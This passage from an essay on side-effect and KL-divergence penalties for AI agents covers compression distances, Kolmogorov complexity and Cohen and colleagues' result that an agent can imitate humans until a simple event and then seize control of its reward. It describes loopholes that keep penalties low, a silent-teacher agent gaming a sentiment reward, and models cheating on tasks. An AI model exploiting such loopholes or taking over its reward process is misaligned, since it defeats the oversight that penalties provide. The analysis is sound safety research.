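The better compressor comes closer to the length of the shortest program in all three size columns, but only the weaker one gives the right distance. Cilibrasi and Vitányi prove that their distance is at most slightly larger than any other computable similarity metric that meets their conditions, but the size of that excess depends on the gap between C(xy) and K(xy), which cannot be computed.

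The error is most dangerous in a reward for mutual information, such as a reward for keeping whatever the history contains. The obvious estimate is C(h) + C(w) − C(hw). Let h and w both be the first million binary digits of π. An ordinary compressor can't shorten these digits, so it stores one copy in full and encodes the second as a repetition, which makes the estimate about a million bits. The true mutual information can't exceed K(h), which is little more than the length of a short program for π. The estimate therefore gives the agent too much reward, and an agent that searches for high rewards will tend to find such cases.

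### Data from nature and data from an agent

Compression distance has worked well in practice despite this discouraging theory. Cilibrasi and Vitányi used it to build a family tree of 24 species from complete mitochondrial DNA, and the tree agreed with accepted biology. They also sorted 36 pieces of pop, jazz and classical music with only six errors. To explain this success, Terwijn and colleagues speculate that natural data contain few regularities like the digits of π, and that a good compressor can detect the regularities they do contain. For such data, C would be close to K, though they add that nobody can prove this.

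The guess seems reasonable for whale DNA and piano music. But a side-effect penalty measures a world that an agent has arranged while trying to keep the penalty low, and the guess gives no reason to expect such a world to resemble natural data.

Some of the differences work in the designer's favour, because the compressor's weaknesses lead it to heavily penalise changes that K penalises only lightly. Scrambling the 1,000 cells with a seed carries a penalty of about 256 bits in theory, but about 8,000 bits with a compressor that can't recover the seed. Adding one to every locker code also carries a penalty of about 8,000 bits instead of almost none, because no stretch of the new record repeats the old one. Most compressors also detect nothing in common between a file and its compressed archive, so replacing one with the other is penalised too.

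A penalty computed with a compressor also penalizes harmless changes of format. Cebrián Ramos points out that Serbian is written in both Latin and Cyrillic, and that a compressor treats the same Serbian text in the two alphabets as two unrelated texts. A short table of letters would convert one into the other. An agent that switched a town's street signs from one alphabet to the other would get about the same penalty as one that replaced them with nonsense of the same length.

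The agent also gets new loopholes, because the penalty is small for any change the compressor can encode in few bits. Compressors that work by copying can encode a long block in few bits even when it has moved. Suppose a record lists the residents of a city house by house, and the agent forces every household to move next door, which shifts the whole list by one entry. A compressor with a large enough memory needs only slightly more copy instructions for this than for an unchanged list, whether it encodes the new list given the old or the old given the new, so even an estimate of information distance stays low.

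### Limits on running time

Limiting how long the programs may run also gives a computable measure. The time-bounded complexity K^t(w|h) is the length of the shortest program that prints w from h within t steps, where t depends on the length of w. A computer can find it by running every short enough program for t steps. This works only in principle, because the 1,000-cell world would require trying up to about 2^8,000 programs.

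Leonid Levin's measure Kt avoids having to pick a limit in advance, as *Theory and Applications of Probabilistic Kolmogorov Complexity* (2022) explains. It adds the logarithm of the running time to the length of the program. A penalty would use the conditional form, which *Asymmetry and Complexity of Nondeterministic Computations* (2026) defines as

Kt(w|h) = the minimum of |p| + ⌈log t⌉ over all programs p that print w from h in at most t steps,

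where |p| is the length of p and the brackets mean rounding up. Each doubling of the running time therefore costs one bit. Kt is computable too. The program that simply contains w sets an upper limit on the total, which leaves only finitely many combinations of program and running time to check.

Each doubling of the running time adds only one bit, so even a long simulation adds little to the penalty. As argued earlier, with a complete record and deterministic laws, a program can get from h to w by simulating the laws and the agent's policy. Suppose the record has 10^30 bits and each step of the simulation takes one operation per bit. Simulating a year in nanosecond steps then takes about 3 × 10^46 operations, which adds about 154 bits to the penalty, whatever the agent did during the year.

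Kt makes more difference in the other direction, where the program recovered h from w by trying all possible states to find each previous one. A state of 10^30 bits has 2^(10^30) possible values, so the search alone would add about 10^30 bits. The distance stays small only if a fast program can run the laws backwards.

A time limit can expose some kinds of scrambling. Terwijn and colleagues prove that for any computable time limit t, there are pairs of n-bit strings whose information distance is at most a constant but whose time-bounded distance is nearly n. They take the first n-bit string u that no program shorter than n bits can print within a time somewhat longer than t. The pair is a random string v and the exclusive-or of v with u. Without a time limit, a short program can turn either string into the other by computing u and applying the exclusive-or. Within the limit t, no program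 much shorter than n bits can do this.

An agent has little use for this kind of scrambling, because it would have to compute u itself. If its own program is shorter than n bits, computing u takes longer than the limit by construction. A fast pseudorandom generator is far more practical, and a time limit doesn't help detect it, because the program that undoes the scrambling is both short and fast. If that program takes 100,000 steps to unscramble the 1,000 cells, Kt is about 256 + 17 = 273 bits plus the generator's code. A stricter limit wouldn't help much, since any program needs time to read h and write w, and a good generator needs only a modest multiple of that time.

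*On the existence of strong proof complexity generators* (2022) gives an extreme case from mathematical logic, a function that stretches a string of length on the order of log m · log log m into m bits in fewer than m^1.5 steps. All of its outputs therefore have low Kt, and they also have low K^t if the time limit t allows that many steps.

Both measures depend on whether a short, fast program exists, whereas a compressor's estimate reflects only the patterns it finds. For the scrambled cells, the measures give about 273 bits and a compressor gives about 8,000.

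## Predictive models as the measure of departure

An ordinary compressor encodes the cells that an agent scrambled with a seed in about 8,000 bits, because it can find only a few kinds of pattern. Language models can find many more. They assign a probability to each possible continuation of a text, and a probability converts directly into a number of bits.

### The coding theorem

Suppose a universal computer receives h as input and reads a series of fair coin tosses in place of a program. The tosses spell out any particular program of n bits with probability 2^(−n). The probability that the computer prints w is therefore

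Q(w|h) = the sum of 2^(−|p|) over all programs p that print w from h.

The coding theorem, which Levin proved for single strings, has the conditional form

−log Q(w|h) = K(w|h), up to a constant.

One half of the proof is short. The shortest program that outputs w given h contributes 2^(−K(w|h)) to the sum Q(w|h), so −log Q(w|h) is at most K(w|h).

The other half must show that if many long programs print w, a short one does too. The probabilities of all possible worlds add up to at most 1, so each world can have its own piece of the interval from 0 to 1, with length equal to its probability. A binary fraction of at most −log Q(w|h) + 2 bits can identify the piece for w, and a program that receives h and this fraction can find the piece and print w.

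However, a computer can only approximate Q from below, so it never has the exact lengths of the pieces. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) solves this by giving w a new, shorter codeword whenever its estimated probability passes a power of 2. The old codewords waste some space, but each takes up half as much as the next, so they all fit if every codeword is about one bit longer.

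In *Conditional Kolmogorov Complexity and Universal Probability*, Vitányi (2012) wrote out the conditional proof in full and warned that the theorem fails if Q is defined by the usual rule for conditional probability, which divides the probability of the pair (w, h) by the probability of h. The error can grow like the logarithm of the length of h, which is on the order of 100 bits for a record of 10^30 bits.

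### Predictors that a computer can run

Q is as uncomputable as K. But Vitányi also proves that Q(w|h) is at least 2^(−K(P)) · P(w|h), up to a constant factor, for every computable predictor P. Taking logarithms gives

K(w|h) ≤ −log P(w|h) + K(P) + c.

Any predictor therefore supplies an upper estimate of the penalty, once we add the length of the predictor's own description.

A language model predicts one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The probability of a text is the product of its tokens' predicted probabilities, so the number of bits it takes is the sum of the bits for each token. A token with a probability of 1/2 takes 1 bit, one with a probability of 99% takes about 0.015 bits, and one with a probability of 1 in 1,000 takes about 10 bits. Arithmetic coding narrows the interval from 0 to 1 with each token and produces a file at most about 2 bits longer than this sum. Training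 a language model means lowering the average number of bits per token, so it also builds a compressor.

The term K(P) is small for a file compressor but can be very large for a neural network, since ten billion 16-bit weights take up to 160 billion bits. The inequality then allows −log P(w|h) to be far below K(w|h), for example when the network has memorized w from its training data. If h contains the training data and code, the term shrinks to the length of a few addresses and instructions, as it did for the agent's policy earlier.

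The 1,000-cell world shows how the choice of predictor affects the penalty. Suppose predictor A assigns each cell a 1 in 1,000 chance of changing, independently of the others, and treats all 255 new values as equally likely. Predictor B is the same as A, except that it assigns a one-in-a-million chance to every cell becoming zero.

| Change | Predictor A, bits | Predictor B, bits | K(w given h), without fixed code |
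| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| One cell gets a new random value | 19 | 19 | 18 |
| Every cell becomes zero | 17,900 | 20 | 0 |
| A 256-bit seed scrambles every cell | 17,900 | 17,900 | 256 |

Predictor A ranks the four changes roughly as a designer would want because it gives no weight to simple rules that affect every cell at once. Predictor B gives weight to one such rule, which lowers the penalty for wiping the world from 17,900 bits to 20. Improving the predictor while keeping λ the same can make the penalty worse, because a predictor that allowed for every simple rule would come close to Q, and its penalties would be close to K(w|h) and have all the same faults.

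### The KL penalty

Developers of language models already penalize departures from a predictor. They first train a base model to imitate human text, then use reinforcement learning to raise its score on a reward model, which is a network trained to predict human preferences. Optimizing that score alone can end in nonsense that the reward model happens to rate highly. The objective therefore includes a penalty:

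expected reward − λ · KL(π‖π₀)

where π is the new policy, π₀ is the base model and KL(π‖π₀) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence that Armstrong rejected for his forecasts. Here it is the average number of extra bits that a text y written by π takes in a code built for π₀ instead of π.

Counting only the extra bits solves the problem of the stirred tea. Suppose the reference policy stirs the tea one time in 100 and the agent always stirs it. If stirring scatters the milk in the same way in both cases, the 3.75 million bits for the milk's position appear in both code lengths and cancel. The divergence is log 100, or about 6.6 bits. Sensor noise also cancels, but so does the randomness in destructive outcomes. If the reference policy has a one-in-a-million chance of overwriting every cell with fresh random bytes, an agent that always does so gets a penalty of only 20 bits.

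With λ applied to natural logarithms, the best policy under this objective has a simple form, which Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, gives along with several bounds:

π(y) is proportional to π₀(y) · e^(r(y)/λ).

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) describes KL-penalized training as a Bayesian update, with the base model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. At a penalty weight of λ = 0.1, one extra point of reward multiplies the odds of a text by e^10, or about 22,000. A text that the base model would never write still has zero probability whatever its reward, but a text it would write once in 22,000 times can become as likely as an ordinary answer.

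Divergence is in nats when computed with natural logarithms, and each nat is about 1.44 bits. To see how much 10 nats allows, suppose a developer draws n answers from the base model and keeps the one with the highest reward. Mroueh proves that, under mild conditions, the distribution of the kept answer diverges from the base model by at most ln n − (n − 1)/n. The developer can therefore pick the best of about 60,000 answers without exceeding 10 nats of divergence.

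### From actions to worlds

The KL penalty compares actions, but a side-effect penalty should compare their effects on the world. The data-processing inequality connects the two comparisons. It states that when two random quantities pass through the same process, which may itself be random, the divergence between the outputs can't exceed the divergence between the inputs.

Let a trajectory be the full sequence of an agent's actions and observations. The environment responds to a given action in the same way under both policies, so its probabilities cancel in the ratio, and the divergence between trajectories is the expected sum of the divergences between actions at each step. The final world also depends on the trajectory in the same way under both policies. So

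KL(worlds under π‖worlds under π₀) ≤ KL(trajectories) = the expected sum of KL(actions) over all steps.

The first step follows from expressing the divergence between trajectory-world pairs in two ways. It equals the divergence between trajectories, because both policies produce the same worlds from the same trajectory. It also equals the divergence between worlds plus the divergence between trajectories that remains once the world is known. That remainder is at least zero, so the divergence between worlds is at most the divergence between trajectories.

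A penalty on actions is therefore at least as strict as one on worlds at the same λ. It can be much stricter, because it penalizes an agent for wording a harmless email differently from the base model, even if the email has the same effect.

Even with this inequality, a limit on KL divergence protects people only from outcomes that the reference policy makes extremely unlikely. Suppose the reference policy causes some disaster with probability q. An agent can make the disaster certain with a divergence of log(1/q), by behaving exactly as the reference does when it causes the disaster. If q is 1 in 1,024, ten bits are enough.

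It also matters whether the designer limits the sum over all steps or the average per step. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) shows this in a simulator of patients with type 1 diabetes, where an agent doses insulin and its reward gives too much weight to insulin's price. A policy that gives slightly less insulin than the base policy each time takes similar actions, but the patient's glucose ends up far outside the healthy range. The data-processing inequality still holds, because many small differences between actions add up. The paper's penalty on actions is a discounted average, and with a discount factor of 0.99, the divergence between the states that the two policies visit can be up to 100 times as large as that average.

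Laidlaw and colleagues therefore penalize differences between the states and actions that the agent's policy visits and those that the base policy visits. They estimate these differences with a second network, trained to distinguish the two policies' visits. They also tried the chi-squared divergence, which grows much faster than KL when the agent visits something the base policy almost never would. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, and higher is better.

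| Training | Glucose control, thousands | Pandemic policy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Base policy | −72.6 | −12.26 |
| Flawed reward, no penalty | −599.0 | −29.57 |
| KL penalty on actions | −73.4 | −12.20 |
| KL penalty on states and actions visited | −48.9 | −11.73 |
| Chi-squared penalty on states and actions visited | −47.6 | −11.17 |
| True reward, no penalty | −43.4 | −2.65 |

The penalty on actions prevented the collapse but barely improved on the base policy, if at all. The penalty on visits did better in both environments. As in the relative-reachability tests, the experimenters chose each penalty's weight using a measure hidden from the agents, in this case the true reward. Laidlaw and colleagues treat the two kinds of penalty as equivalent for a language model that gives a single answer, because the action is also the outcome. They expect the difference to matter once models hold long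 conversations or use tools.

### A simple rule within the budget

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that even a tight limit on the total divergence from a model that imitates trustworthy people becomes unreliable when that model is a very good Bayesian predictor.

Part of the problem is the direction of the divergence. Training an imitator makes KL(people‖imitator) small, and the penalty makes KL(agent‖imitator) small, but neither makes KL(agent‖people) small. Suppose people never press a certain button, but the imitator's training data can't establish this, so the imitator presses it with probability 1 in 1,000. KL(people‖imitator) is then only 0.0014 bits. If an agent copies the imitator exactly, KL(agent‖imitator) is zero, but KL(agent‖people) is infinite.

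Their main theorem uses an idealized imitator, called ξ, that follows Solomonoff's method of prediction. It mixes the predictions of all programs, giving each a prior weight of 2^(−length), and updates the weights as data arrive. Trusted humans take the first actions in one long sequence of actions and observations, and an agent with a utility function U then takes over, subject to a limit on its total divergence from ξ. Let E be an event that has just happened for the first time, and let v be any value below the best that an unrestricted agent could expect. The theorem states that some policy achieves more than v while its divergence from ξ, in bits, stays below

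K(E) + K(U) + K(v · ξ(history)) + d.

Here d is a small constant. The third term is there because the program in the proof searches for a good enough policy and needs a number that tells it when to stop. Cohen and colleagues point out that v can be adjusted to make that number simple. (They divide the bound by log 2. If the logarithms are natural, they should multiply instead, but the theorem holds either way, since dividing only makes the bound looser.)

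For each program in the mixture, the proof builds a variant that behaves like the original until E happens, then searches for a policy worth more than v and follows it. The variant is longer than the original by at most Δ, the sum above, so its prior weight is at least 2^(−Δ) times the original's. Because E has never happened before, the two programs have made identical predictions so far, and the data have not changed their relative weights. Together, the variants hold more than a 2^(−Δ) share of the mixture. ξ therefore assigns every sequence of actions at least 2^(−Δ) times the probability that the high-scoring policy assigns it, which limits the divergence to Δ bits.

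That limit covers the rest of the agent's life. Suppose E takes 20 bits to specify and the behaviour X that follows takes 30 bits, including all fixed code. Suppose also that each action in X has a probability of 1/32, or 5 bits, under ordinary human behaviour. The next table compares a predictor that models only ordinary behaviour with a Bayesian one that gives the rule "imitate until E, then do X" a weight of 2^(−50).

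| Steps of X so far | Ordinary predictor, total bits | Bayesian predictor, total bits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 5 | 25 | 25 |
| 10 | 50 | 49 |
| 20 | 100 | 50 |
| 10,000 | 50,000 | 50 |

After ten steps, the Bayesian predictor assigns the two explanations about equal probability. From then on it assigns X more and more probability, so continuing adds almost nothing to the agent's penalty. Over 10,000 steps, the penalty averages 0.005 bits per step. An agent that departs usefully from human behaviour by 0.01 bits per step needs a budget of 100 bits over the same period, twice what X requires.

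The bound on K(w|h) has the same fault, since it counted the policy's description once, however much it changed. If the agent acts deterministically, its divergence from ξ is roughly the conditional complexity of its actions given the history and the observations, so the KL penalty becomes a penalty on the description length of those actions.

For an agent that maximizes a sum of rewards, U is a very short program. Cohen and colleagues conclude that if the agent can get the most reward by seizing control of the process that delivers it, the agent could imitate people, using none of the budget, until a simple new event occurs, and then take over.

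More training data would help if it made every possible new event complex, but the paper proves that it barely does. The event "the clock reaches step T" is always new, and it is as complex as the number T. Round numbers such as 10^15 are simple, and a larger one always lies ahead. As time passes, the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. But the next simple event may lie far beyond the agent's lifetime, so this result alone doesn't ensure that the agent will get its opportunity.

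Other penalties can be worse than KL divergence. If the designer limits total variation distance, which adds up the absolute differences between probabilities, the agent raises the probability only of actions that are optimal for its flawed utility function, even if the base policy perfectly imitates the trusted people. A finite KL divergence at least prevents the agent from taking actions that have zero probability under the base policy.

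### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument on Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model. An agent played a teacher in a written conversation, and the base model played the student. A separate classifier rated how positive each student reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and this rating was the agent's reward. Each conversation ended after 256 tokens.

The experimenters had trouble tuning an ordinary KL penalty. Once the agent found a rewarding strategy, the reward outweighed the penalty, but a higher penalty kept the agent from learning anything. They therefore built a policy network that could not exceed a KL budget of 10 or 20 nats per conversation.

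With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student also said nothing, and the classifier rated its empty replies as neutral, worth 0.5 each. The agent also switched from double to single spacing, which fitted more replies into the conversation. It used most of its budget near the start, because the base model soon assigned a high probability to continued silence. With 10 nats, the agent shifted toward the same behavior, but with less success.

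When GPT-3.5-turbo, another language model, compared pairs of transcripts, it chose the base model's teacher over the 20-nat teacher 88.7% of the time and over the 10-nat teacher 84.7% of the time. Doubling the length of the conversation without raising the budget didn't weaken the effect. Empty replies stayed about as frequent with the 10-nat budget and became more frequent with the 20-nat budget.

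Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 (about e^10) real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly ignores remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you". They infer that the agent was further from real teachers than from the model of them.

The experiment supports the claim that a simple pattern needs only a small budget, however long it lasts. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that it does not show that high-scoring policies are generally simple. Silence is simple for reasons unrelated to the reward. They also did only seven runs and discarded one because the agent had learned too little, and the damage in the experiment was rudeness. The theorem concerns a predictor that nobody can run, so how far it applies to real models depends on whether they give similar weight to simple rules in new situations.

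### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose a different base policy, a pessimistic imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model of the trusted people assigns to it. Suppose two models remain plausible. One assigns a probability of 0.7 to action A and 0.3 to action B, and the other assigns 0.5 to each. The imitator then takes A with probability 0.5 and B with probability 0.3, and it asks a human for help with probability 0.2.

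If the true model is among the plausible ones, the pessimistic probability of an action is never higher than the true one. An agent's divergence from the pessimistic imitator is then at least as large as its divergence from people, so limiting the divergence from the imitator also limits the divergence from people. If people would never do X, the pessimistic imitator assigns X a probability of zero, and any finite limit on divergence rules X out. The rule "imitate until E, then do X" no longer helps the agent, because a single plausible model that excludes X is enough to rule it out.

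A model counts as plausible if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all the models ranked above it. To include the true model with probability 1 − δ, the designer has to set α below δ times that model's prior weight. If describing human behaviour takes a million bits, α must be below 2^(−1,000,000), so a vast range of models will count as plausible. These models will often disagree at first, so the agent will often have to ask. Cohen and colleagues cite a proof that the cubes of the probabilities of asking have a finite sum over all time, which means requests eventually become rare.

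Nobody knows how to compute a good approximation of this imitator. Cohen and colleagues mention using several models in place of the full set, but hesitate to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, because the models might all miss the same possibility. They also expect any such penalty to limit how far an agent can surpass people.

### Replies and current practice

Commenters on the LessWrong post *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* focused on that last limitation. One wrote that the plan works until someone wants an AI to do what they couldn't do themselves. Another thought that rewards can cover more than imitation can, since a person could confidently reward a cure for malaria that involved steps no human would have taken. The limitation is serious for any penalty on actions. A penalty on worlds avoids part of it by allowing unfamiliar steps that lead to a familiar result,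 but it would still penalize the cure, because a world without malaria is a large departure.

A third commenter compared the silent teacher to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to fool an image classifier, and suggested applying the KL penalty to high-level summaries as well as to tokens. A summary depends only on the text, so by the data-processing inequality, the divergence between summaries can't exceed the divergence between texts. The addition would help only if the penalty weighted divergence between summaries more heavily, or if a separate predictor of summaries assigned lower probability to strange ones. Choosing heavier weights requires deciding which features of a text matter, as weighting the parts of a world did.

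*How load bearing is KL divergence from a known good base*, a forum question, traces how training methods limit change. Trust region policy optimization (2015) limits each update's divergence from the current policy, and PPO (2017) achieves a similar limit by clipping the ratio of new to old probabilities. Neither keeps the agent near its starting point, because many small updates can add up. Group-relative preference optimization (2024), as the post calls it, adds a KL penalty relative to a reference model. A commenter argues that this penalty mostly keeps sentences natural and does little to restrain long-term plans, so a model can justify cheating on its task in fluent prose. This fits the 50-bit rule, since a change of plan can take few bits while gibberish takes many bits in every sentence.

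The conference version of *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) still states that all cutting-edge language models are trained with KL regularization to a predictive base policy. This claim is hard to verify for the strongest models of 2026, because their developers publish few details of their training. No one seems to have repeated the paper's silent-teacher experiment on a stronger model.

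*Conformal Policy Control*, a 2026 machine-learning conference paper, uses data from a safe reference policy to decide how far a new policy may depart from it. The user sets an acceptable risk of violating a constraint, and the method guarantees that the risk stays within that limit, without assuming that the user has the right model of the world. Someone still has to write the constraint, which again means specifying what to protect, such as the vase.
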